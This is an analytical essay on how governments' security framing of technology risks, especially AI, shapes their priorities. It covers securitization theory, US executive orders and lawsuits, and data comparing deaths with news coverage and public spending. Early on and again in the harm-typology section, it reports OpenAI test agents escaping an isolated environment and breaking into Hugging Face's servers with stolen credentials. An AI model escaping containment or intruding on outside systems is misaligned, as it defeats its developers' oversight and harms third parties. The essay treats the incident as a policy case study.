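# How National Security Framing Shapes Which Technology Risks Governments Prioritise

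## What it means to treat a technology risk as a security matter

National security framing means presenting a problem as a threat to the state, so that defence, intelligence or emergency measures seem the right response. Governments have framed encryption software, telecoms equipment and computer chips this way, and now do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). Most technology risks go to ordinary regulators instead. For example, a transport agency recalls cars with bad brakes, a medicines regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale, and a consumer authority hears complaints about dishonest sellers.

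Governments currently treat AI risks both as security matters and as matters of ordinary law, sometimes over the same fault. In July 2026, software agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on state law against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those at issue, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the suit singles out one of them. The Federal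 Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, had already subpoenaed OpenAI and its rival Anthropic over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

When a government treats a technology risk as a security matter, other offices handle it. On June 2, 2026, some weeks before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to build a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release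 it to other trusted partners.

Outsiders see very little of how the US government evaluates AI models for security risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish the wider framework either.

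The Hugging Face attack drew a security response as well as a consumer one. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". The bill would let US officials order a company to shut down a model that puts human life or the economy at risk, and would give powers to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu, in *White House monitors OpenAI’s rogue AI incident*.

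### The frame and the risk

The communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as a matter of "selection and salience", meaning that a speaker or writer picks out parts of a situation and makes them prominent. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the passage, in which he adds that the selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy.

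All four are easy to find in Bonta's complaint. The problem is danger to the public and misleading promises to customers. The cause is a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, the company is to blame, and the remedy is a court order. Bonta also complains that public talk of the attack has evoked science fiction about "rogue" AI, when OpenAI had simply tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In Trump's order, the problem is external threats to the nation's computer systems and the theft of American inventions. Adversaries and criminals are to blame, AI companies are partners, and the remedies are cyber defence, classified tests and prosecution. In one section, Trump tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. It is not obvious who would be prosecuted when, as in July, nobody told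 the agents to attack.

The two documents also differ in their referent object, the thing said to need protection. For Bonta it is mainly the public and the people who use OpenAI's services, and for Trump it is mainly the country. The referent object also varies between governments. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, Chinese institutions treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development.

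Framing a risk as a security matter does not in itself alter the risk. The chance that an AI agent escapes from a test, and the damage it then does, depend on the model, the test environment and whoever is monitoring the logs. Framing can change those things only later, through what people do because of it. Someone can therefore think a risk is grave and still doubt that an intelligence agency should handle it. The word "framing" does not imply exaggeration either, since some technologies do threaten states and an official who says so is right. Securitization is the process by which an actor persuades an audience that an issue is an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. Framing is weaker, because an official can frame an issue as a security matter without persuading anyone.

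A security frame can mean more government control, but in AI policy it is often used to argue for less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, a choice with several legitimate answers becomes a yes-or-no question about national survival, and anyone who proposes regulation has an almost impossible case to make. The paper cites OpenAI and Google, which both used the language of global competition when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Trump's order shows both tendencies, since it brings in the NSA but opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

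### Safety and security

In English, safety means preventing harm from any cause, while security usually implies an attacker. Metal fatigue is an aviation safety problem, for example, while hijacking is an airport security problem. Some languages use one word for both safety and security. Chinese uses *ānquán*, as the Center for AI Policy noted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws a sharper line, restricting safety to unintended harm and defining security as resilience against intentional attack. It concedes that much of the field uses safety as the umbrella term. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, for instance, counts malicious use as a safety problem. The broad sense is more useful here because it lets "non-adversarial" refer to harm that nobody intends.

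Lin and colleagues explain why the difference matters with an example from message transmission. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, and if his result differs from *S*, he knows that noise has damaged the text. But if an intruder, Eve, rewrites the message and computes a new checksum to match, Bob's check still passes. To catch Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold.

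Noise corrupts data at random, whereas an attacker can study the checksum meant to detect corruption and work around it. Engineers can therefore use statistics to protect against accidents, by testing the system under the conditions it will meet, measuring how often it fails and fixing the common failures. To protect against attackers, they have to assume that someone will look for the one condition nobody tested. A security team starts by identifying an asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary could use, so its method does not apply to risks without an adversary. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hospital's AI system that is secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased against some patients. Such a system would pass a penetration test despite the bias.

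Safety and security measures can also interfere with each other, a problem nuclear engineers have dealt with for decades. Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) give the example of power plant barriers that delay intruders but, in an accident, also slow down rescuers and workers trying to get out. A reactor's containment structure, by contrast, serves both purposes because it keeps radioactive material in and attackers out. The agency's rule, stated in its *New Publication* notice on the subject, is that neither set of measures may compromise the other.

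Openness is the most contentious issue for AI. People who want to prevent accidents want test results published so that other developers can learn from them, but a published weakness also helps attackers. Semafor gave both sides in a column on the White House framework. On one side, nobody approves medicines by secret methods or tests car safety in secret, and secrecy does little for public confidence in the testers. On the other, the tests may give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Both points seem right, and how much weight each deserves depends on the test's purpose. Secrecy is easy to defend when testing whether a model can find unknown holes in banking software, but much harder when testing whether it gives dangerous advice to diabetics.

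### Four combinations of harm

Debates about AI risk often run together two distinctions. One concerns size. A catastrophic AI risk is a possible event with mass casualties, very large economic loss or comparable damage to society. An everyday AI harm is one that AI already does to individuals in ordinary use, such as fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy or bad advice. The other distinction concerns intent. An adversarial risk comes from someone who means to do harm, and a non-adversarial risk comes from accident, error or ordinary use. Any size can go with any intent:

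| | Adversarial | Non-adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic** | A terrorist group uses AI to help make a biological weapon | An AI system that controls an electricity grid malfunctions and causes a long national blackout |
| **Everyday** | A criminal uses AI to trick a pensioner out of savings | A chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data |

The blackout is the example people tend to forget. Nobody attacked the grid, and intelligence about foreign hackers would not have prevented the failure, even though a catastrophe sounds like a matter for the security services. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi is a real case from the nuclear industry. An earthquake and tsunami caused it, and according to the foreword to an IAEA (2023) report, it reinforced the need to re-examine the safety regime.

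An institution that defines its job as dealing with adversaries will take on the risks in the left-hand column of the table, including fraud, and leave those in the right-hand column to others. The Center for AI Policy raised this worry in February 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane works. Courts and consumer agencies often deal with the everyday harms in the right-hand column, but no institution is as obviously responsible for the malfunctioning grid.

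The Hugging Face attack does not fit neatly into the table. To the victim it looked like any other intrusion, because the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. But no person intended it, so it was non-adversarial by the definition above, and Lin and colleagues likewise class misaligned objectives as a safety problem rather than a security one. Hugging Face needed security measures to keep the agents out, while OpenAI needed safety measures to contain them. The attack was far from catastrophic, but Bonta's complaint includes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which could also happen without a human enemy.

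Everyday harms can also be large in total. One fraud ruins one household, but a million frauds can cost more than a disaster that makes the front page for a month. Unlike a disaster, everyday harms happen to one person at a time, so no single day stands out.

### Four measures of priority

A government's priority for a risk is the share of attention, money, law or staff it gives that risk. Attention means the speeches, strategies and deadlines that officials devote to the risk. Money means budgets and grants. Law means duties, powers and penalties, and any exemptions from them. Staff means the number and skills of the people working on the risk. A government can give a risk much more of one of these than another. Executive Order 14409 is a useful example because it involves all four.

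Advanced AI receives a lot of attention from the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks for federal agencies, eight of them with a deadline of 30 or 60 days. By late August the NSA had a key role in the testing programme, and a top official there wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

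The Congressional Research Service observed that Trump's order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the new clearinghouse it must lead, which is to coordinate the search for software flaws. Trump also asked the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had money available for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. The order expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists but does not say how many should be hired. Those recruits will know about intrusions and patches, but they are unlikely to be the ones who notice that a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

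Law is the hardest to score. The order adds no new legal duties for developers. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, and prosecutors are to make more use of existing criminal statutes. But in the same month, Forlini reported, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively off the market until the company had strengthened their security. This was very forceful regulation, and it required no new statute. The federal framework had no guidelines for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), whereas the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

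So security framing may increase the attention a government gives a risk without increasing the money it spends on that risk in the same year. The claim that framing "raises the priority" of a risk therefore needs to be checked separately for each measure.

To test whether the security frame changes a government's priorities, researchers need to compare how the government treats the same risk, or a close match, with and without a security description. Comparing risks that carry the security label with risks that lack it is not enough, because officials may apply the label to risks they already consider grave, in which case the label would follow from the priority instead of causing it.

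A second question is whether the resulting priorities fit the harm a risk has done or is likely to do. Evidence that the security frame changes priorities doesn't answer this, since the frame might move a great deal of money towards a risk that deserved it. Nor does threat perception, meaning how dangerous a person or institution judges something to be, because the judgement may be wrong. Fraud and bad medical advice have victims who can be counted. Catastrophic AI risks have no such record, and estimates of them vary widely with the assumptions. If an event would kill ten million people, a yearly chance of one in a thousand gives an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, while a chance of one in a hundred thousand gives 100. Two experts who disagreed by that much could look at the same budget and disagree about whether it was recklessly small or wasteful.

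## Theories of why a security frame changes priorities

Most research on this question goes back to *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School. Earlier work on security had mostly dealt with armed force and treated threats as facts about the world. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody says it is one and somebody else agrees. On this view, a river, a currency or a piece of software can become a security issue, just as a tank division can.

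Their account has five parts. An actor, often a politician or official, presents something as an existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of a "referent object". An audience accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the actor can take extraordinary measures, which go "beyond rules that would otherwise bind" in the book's phrase, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*. The attempt at persuasion is a "securitizing move", and it becomes securitization only if the audience accepts the claim.

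In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) mentions the proposal as an example of how far securitization might go. The commission is the actor, and the audience is Congress, which would have to fund the programme. The threat is that China develops the technology first, and the referent object is the United States and its place in the world. The programme is the extraordinary measure, since Washington normally leaves building commercial software to companies. The recommendation alone is only a securitizing move. Calling it securitization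 would require evidence that Congress accepted the argument and acted on it.

*Securitization and Desecuritization* (Wæver, 1995) gives one reason why a risk moves up the government's list once it is accepted as a security problem. Wæver defines a security problem as one that can undercut the political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". The state has to deal with such a threat first, because its plans for pensions and road repairs no longer matter if it stops existing as a sovereign unit. Wæver compares this with war. A government makes a political decision to enter a war, but must then fight by the logic of war or lose. He also treats saying "security" as an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. An official who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary, and Wæver saw that elites could easily use this right for their own purposes.

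Taken literally, this theory overstates the effect of a security frame, because it predicts that security problems always get immediate top priority. Executive Order 14409 set many deadlines for AI security but relied on existing appropriations.

### Who has to agree

Wæver wrote in 1995 that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". By 1998 he and his co-authors held that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", which made the audience, rather than the speaker, decisive. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, reports that several scholars later criticised the Copenhagen School for never saying who the audience was or how anyone could tell that it had accepted.

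Thierry Balzacq gave the audience a much larger role. In his definition, the actor uses metaphors, analogies, stereotypes, images and emotions to persuade the audience that the referent object is critically vulnerable and that the threat is so unprecedented that a policy designed for it must start immediately. Context also gives some speakers more authority than others. A warning about AI from the director of the NSA will have more influence in Congress than the same warning from a graduate student.

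A security argument also usually has more than one audience. Paul Roe studied the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 and separated moral support from formal support. Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but got Parliament's agreement, and that was enough to go to war. *‘Securitization’ revisited* uses the term "enabling audience" for the people who can empower the actor. Congress would be the enabling audience for a new Manhattan Project. For export controls on an AI model, it may be a few officials who already hold the power, in which case a poll showing that the public is unmoved would be of little use in predicting what the government will do.

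### Security as routine work

Another group of scholars, the Paris School, thinks this focus on speeches is misplaced. They draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the philosopher Michel Foucault to study what police officers, border guards and intelligence officers do day to day. These professionals share habits, databases and ideas about what counts as knowledge of a threat, and they tend to take on neighbouring problems. Didier Bigo argues that they brought migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together on one "security continuum". Officials then handled migration as a security matter without anyone having to declare an emergency, and they paid less attention to issues such as social inequality.

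Balzacq found that when the European Union made its security databases work together, some staff became security professionals for the first time. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones where airports hold arriving travellers. Governments set these zones up through ordinary laws, even though they seem exceptional. If this is typical, researchers who look only for emergency powers will miss much securitization.

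The Paris account fits Executive Order 14409 better than the Copenhagen one. Little in the order breaks the normal rules, but it gives the NSA and other agencies regular new work on AI, and such routines can outlast the president who started them. However, if any regular work by security staff is a sign of securitization, as the Paris approach suggests, it is hard to say when securitization began or what would count as its absence.

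### From frame to priority

Neither school set out to explain budgets, but their work suggests several routes by which a security frame could change a government's priorities.

The most direct theory is that a security frame creates urgency. Officials who believe survival is at stake will act on weaker evidence and use powers they would otherwise leave alone. In 2019 Jade Leung predicted that states would increasingly restrict AI developers, particularly through export controls justified by national security, and the controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 were an example. But ordinary regulators can also act quickly and severely, as when they ground an airline's fleet. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that President Biden's 2023 order, which made developers of the largest models report on training and test results, required nothing unusual by the standards of medicines or aviation.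 They think a government would need securitization for something much stronger, such as registering, monitoring and controlling every AI system above a certain capability. So urgency should matter most for the laws governments apply to a risk, and mainly for the most severe ones.

A second way a security frame changes priorities is by directing risks to agencies that already exist. A risk described as a matter of defence or intelligence goes to an agency with a budget, cleared staff and a procurement office, while a risk described as unfairness may go to a small regulator with a long backlog, or to no agency at all. In the United States, the parts of the Department of Homeland Security that deal with weapons of mass destruction and with cybersecurity have both become involved in AI. Such agencies will probably spend on what they already know how to do.

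Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer some evidence that the institution shapes the frame. They coded 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, using 30 codes such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization". In Biden's 2023 order, regulation made up 20.3% of codings and militarization 1.6%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the figures were 3.3% and 10.7%, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the commission's language "threat-based" because the commission names an enemy and presses for urgent action. They call the language of Biden's order "risk-based" because it is about diffuse dangers that a government has to keep managing.

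The finding complicates the second route because it suggests that causation can also run the other way. If security agencies produce security frames, a government that had already handed AI to those agencies would generate the frame as a by-product. However, it is not very surprising that a national security commission wrote about national security, and the sample is small. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note, the pattern could also reflect which president was in office as much as which institution was writing. Word counts also don't show where any money went.

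Secrecy is a third way a security frame changes priorities. Threat-based language is often used to justify secrecy, and fewer people can object once the evidence is classified. An outside economist cannot argue that a programme costs too much per life saved without seeing its costs or the estimate of lives saved. Officials with clearances then compare the programme with other security programmes, and perhaps never with a consumer hotline. This could protect the programme's funding for years, but it could also reduce public attention to the same risk, since journalists have little to report. Secrecy also makes these effects harder to study, because outsiders cannot count a classified budget.

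Finally, people with something to gain can adopt the frame. Officials may want a larger agency, and companies may want contracts or lighter rules. Two recent papers make this argument about AI.

### The frame as an argument against rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, reviews what AI companies asked for in their March 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that state AI laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models and gave national security as one reason. Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

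The companies certainly used the security frame, but it is less clear that they gained anything from it. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the companies sent in their submissions. Google's submission repeats the new administration's own goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so the company seems to have adopted language its audience already liked. Without the security argument, the companies might have asked for the same relief on grounds of jobs or innovation. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about privacy in 2018, his notes included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

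In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned of losing the race to China. Abiri calls this argument "nearly irresistible", but Congress did not enact the moratorium. China's record is also mixed. Its leaders describe AI as a contest between great powers, and in July 2023 its regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept the security assessments and the rules on content.

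Abiri mainly argues that deregulation would not bring security even if governments chose it for that reason. The security case for deregulation assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing a ranking of chatbots in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure at the time. This is good evidence that leads in chatbot quality don't last, but weaker evidence about military uses, where secrecy and access to equipment matter more.

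The evidence against the second assumption is weaker. Firms that completed tests in a "sandbox" run by Britain's financial regulator, where they could try out products under supervision, received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But firms that get through such a programme were probably stronger to begin with. To show that China regulates AI too, Abiri mentions that a mandatory security assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. But this is also an example of regulation slowing a company down, and six months is a long time if leads last only months. Abiri could answer that a lead so short isn't worth giving up safeguards for. That depends on the third assumption, where the paper relies largely on expert warnings about biological weapons and on incidents such as election deepfakes. These show that AI can endanger a country, but not how much of the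 danger different rules would have prevented.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a narrower claim about military AI. They argue that talk of an arms race has lowered the safety standard AI systems have to meet, and that this will leave American forces easier to attack. Their model of good practice is the nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accepted in everyday life. Safety engineers still use numerical limits. At the strictest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with AI companies' frameworks, which make claims without figures, such as that a model will not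 cause "large-scale catastrophe".

The contrast is fair, but it doesn't show that the arms-race frame is to blame. Starr did his work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, as Khlaaf and Myers West themselves stress, so a government can evidently take a rival seriously and still keep strict limits. By their own account, the bigger difference is who sets the limits. Elected representatives and regulators had a large part in setting the older ones, while AI companies now largely choose their own. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that nobody has yet agreed on risk thresholds for AI, so there was no threshold to lower. Their best example is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which they say tested general capabilities instead of following established defence practice, and was replaced by a unit for "rapid" experimentation. To prove their point, they would need to compare the standard one military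 system had to meet with the standard for its AI-based successor, which they don't do.

Both papers establish that interested parties use the security frame. How much deregulation or lowered safety results from it remains open.

### Is securitization a bad thing?

In a 2012 review of this debate, Roe found that theorists tended to see securitization as harmful because it weakens democratic procedure and spares elites scrutiny. Wæver had already been wary of calling environmental damage a security problem. He argued that the word "security" still suggests a threat and a defence and gives the state a leading role, which is "not always an improvement".

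Daniel Deudney's *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990) had made a related case. He feared that environmentalists who borrowed the language of national security would stir up nationalism, which is harmful when a problem crosses borders and neighbours must cooperate to solve it. Anatol Lieven took the other side in *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020). He thought governments had not securitized climate change nearly enough, and that doing so would encourage military officers, the one kind of expert whom conservatives widely respect, to speak out. Lieven admits that states can overreact, citing the "wars" on terror and drugs. Both writers expect the security frame to mobilise people, but they disagree about whether anyone can control how people respond.

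For AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the effect of a security frame depends on what officials say the threat is. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might limit what models can do in biology and tighten the screening of DNA orders, which would make other countries safer too. As a precedent, states first gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated a treaty. But if officials say the threat is a rival winning the AI race, they have reason to take risks with safety. In the extreme case, a country might attack a rival's data centres before the rival finishes a decisive system. Asking which threat officials have in mind seems better than asking whether securitization is good or bad in general, although the argument so far rests on hypothetical cases and an analogy.

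### Explaining successes after the fact

A more basic objection is that the theory cannot be proved wrong. Researchers have mostly studied cases in which securitization succeeded, as *‘Securitization’ revisited* acknowledges, and it is easy to look back from a new policy and find an alarming speech that preceded it. In a study of trafficking in Central Asia, Nicole Jackson suggested, as a remedy, that a change in policy could serve as the sign that an audience has accepted a securitizing move. This makes the problem worse, because if a policy change defines securitization, it can't also be evidence of what securitization does.

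Defenders reply that researchers can identify acceptance separately, from votes, mandates and opinion polls, and can study moves that failed. This helps if researchers choose the audience in advance. Blair's case for war would count as a failure if the audience was the British public and as a success if it was Parliament, so a researcher who chose the audience afterwards could make the theory fit either way. The moratorium on state AI laws is a useful case because its supporters used the security frame, the audience whose approval they needed was obvious, and the measure did not pass.

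Critics also object that the theory sets aside whether the threat is real. Balzacq says that securitization can succeed without a real threat. The standard example is the war in Iraq, where George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons ready to use. Defenders answer that they are explaining how people come to treat something as a threat, and that judging how dangerous it is requires different evidence. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves open how much the danger itself explains a government's priorities. Uriel Abulof complains that the field has paid too little attention to societies that live with deep uncertainty about their own survival, such as Israel. Where a danger is grave and visible, it may produce both the frame and the spending, and the frame may add little. Terrorism gets more attention than road accidents despite killing fewer people, but that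 mismatch alone does not show that securitization is the cause.

### What the theories predict

Each route implies something that researchers could look for, and something that would count against it.

| Route | What researchers should find if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | People accept harsher measures when the same risk comes with a security description | Support stays the same under either description |
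| Existing agencies | When a security body takes over an AI risk, staff and money move towards adversarial risks | The mix of work stays as it was |
| Secrecy | Security agencies publish less and face fewer legal duties than civilian agencies doing similar work | Both kinds of agency disclose about as much |
| Interested parties | Lawmakers relax rules more often when companies argue from security than when they argue from cost | Companies get the same relief with either argument |

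A rival prediction is that a security frame also helps governments address the risks it leaves out. Money for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon also pays for engineers, computers and access to the model, and the same team could then test for bad medical advice. Rules that make companies guard their models against foreign spies also protect those models from criminals. If this is right, work on everyday harms should receive more money and expertise after a government starts treating AI as a security issue than before.

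Both sides could claim to be right unless researchers distinguish the amount spent on a risk from its share of the budget. For example, an institute might spend £8 million a year on deliberate misuse and £2 million on bias, then £27 million and £3 million after a minister declares AI a security matter. Bias work would have lost priority as a share of the budget, falling from 20% to 10%, but its funding would have grown by half, and the people it protects may still be better off.

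Comparing fraud with bias is a good way to test this. Both are everyday harms, but fraud has an adversary and bias usually does not. If security bodies only take on risks that resemble their existing work, a security frame should raise the priority of fraud but not of bias. If money and expertise spread to other risks, the frame should raise the priority of both.

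## Comparing deaths with news coverage and public spending

Road traffic kills about 150,000 people a year in the 56 countries of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which include the United States and Canada. Terrorists killed an average of 5,312 people a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, less than 5% as many. *Prismatic Security*, by Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde, makes this comparison and points out that terrorism is nevertheless a top priority in security debates, while governments leave road deaths to ordinary politics and traffic law. People tend to see each road death as an individual misfortune, so they don't usually demand extraordinary measures.

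Zwitter and de Wilde count deaths but don't measure how much priority each risk receives. Other researchers have tried to measure both, some using the number of news articles to gauge priority and others using laws and public spending.

### What the news covers

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares causes of death in the United States with news coverage in 2023. It includes the 12 leading causes of death, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. Together, these causes accounted for 76% of all deaths. The researchers counted articles about each cause in the New York Times, in the Washington Post and on the Fox News website. They included an article only if it mentioned the cause several times, which excluded most obituaries that name an illness in passing (Acisu, 2025, methods document).

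Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths in the sample but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Coverage differed little among the three outlets, despite their different politics. Acisu repeated the count with more than 200 American news sources and found similar shares, with slightly less coverage of terrorism.

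The figure of 18,000 is less informative than it looks, because terrorists killed only 16 people in the United States that year and almost any coverage would have produced an enormous ratio. The ratio implies that about 12% of the newspaper's articles on these causes dealt with terrorism. If terrorists had killed as many Americans as in 2001, the same coverage would have given a ratio of about 100. The article count also includes stories about terrorism abroad, in the year Hamas attacked Israel, while the death count includes only American deaths. These problems don't affect the finding that heart disease is neglected.

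Using data from many years keeps one quiet year from skewing the comparison. For a 2025 study, Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, collected 823,406 articles on 14 risks from major American outlets between 1999 and 2020, according to CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog*. Isch's *Death in the news* reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism, even though the period includes the September 11 attacks. Changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of changes in coverage.

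Isch also examined about 100 articles on each risk to see what remedies they discussed. Terrorism coverage focused most on government policy. Diabetes coverage focused on it least, dealing instead with medical technology and patients' habits, which fits Zwitter and de Wilde's remark about individual misfortune. The remedies discussed may matter more to governments than the number of articles, because readers who hear only about diet and exercise have little reason to ask for a law.

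Bomlitz and Brezis (2008), in *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media*, found that the respiratory disease SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen people in 2003 but drew over 100,000 media reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed nearly a million Americans. But deaths in a given year can be a poor guide to how much coverage a risk deserves. A related coronavirus caused a pandemic seventeen years later, so reporters had good reason to take SARS seriously.

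News coverage may influence officials, but only laws, budgets and staffing show what governments have prioritised. Newspapers need something new to report, and heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so covering those deaths would mean repeating the same story. A health ministry can fund the same programme for 30 years because its work doesn't have to be new.

### Laws and budgets

*Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) ranks ten underlying causes of death in the United States, such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms, by deaths, news coverage, legislation in Congress and federal health grants between 2010 and 2019. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with deaths was 0.19 for laws passed, 0.16 for grants, and −0.02 and 0.18 for news coverage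 in two databases. Federal laws and grants therefore matched deaths hardly better than news coverage did.

Tobacco killed about 440,000 people in 2017. Tobacco research received less than a tenth of the money that went to research on sexual behaviour, a category that includes HIV and accounted for 14,000 deaths. Pilar and colleagues found no grants for firearms research from 2010 to 2014.

These correlations are imprecise because they cover only ten causes, and the grants come from a single department, so money spent elsewhere on road safety is missing. Some of the mismatch may reflect success. Deaths linked to sexual behaviour fell by more than half between 1990 and 2017, and research on HIV probably helped. Hardly any of these risks is labelled a security issue, so if governments fail to match money to deaths among ordinary health risks, a similar mismatch for terrorism doesn't show that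 security framing caused it.

By 2009, federal, state and local governments in the United States were together spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the September 11 attacks, according to *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014). This figure excludes private spending and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2014, Mueller and Stewart put total spending on domestic counterterrorism at about $100 billion a year. Islamist extremists had by then killed 19 people in the United States since the 2001 attacks.

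To judge such a sum, economists ask how much a government should pay to prevent one death. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested about $7 million, or perhaps twice that for risks that people especially fear. At $14 million per life, the $100 billion would have to prevent about 7,000 deaths a year. Mueller and Stewart calculate that, at $7 million per life, the Los Angeles police would need to save 185 lives a year to justify their $1.3 billion budget. It is easy to believe that they save that many in a city with about 300 homicides and a similar number of road deaths a year.

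A review of 132 federal decisions on cancer-causing substances found that agencies never acted when the yearly risk of death was below 1 in 700,000. The yearly risk of dying from terrorism in the United States between 1970 and 2012, including the 2001 attacks, was lower still, at about 1 in 4 million. In Northern Ireland it was 1 in 49,000, so the same threshold would not rule out action there.

### The cost of saving a life

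A national total says nothing about which programmes work. In 2008 Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, examined two measures meant to stop hijackers from crashing airliners into buildings. One was the hardened cockpit door, and the other was the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights. They used a simple formula:

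cost per life saved = *C* / (*R* × *F*)

*C* is the measure's yearly cost, *F* is the number of deaths expected each year without the new security measures, and *R* is the share of those deaths that the measure prevents.

Stewart and Mueller assume that without the new measures, terrorists would repeat the 2001 attacks once a decade. Each repeat would kill about 3,000 people, so *F* is 300 deaths a year.

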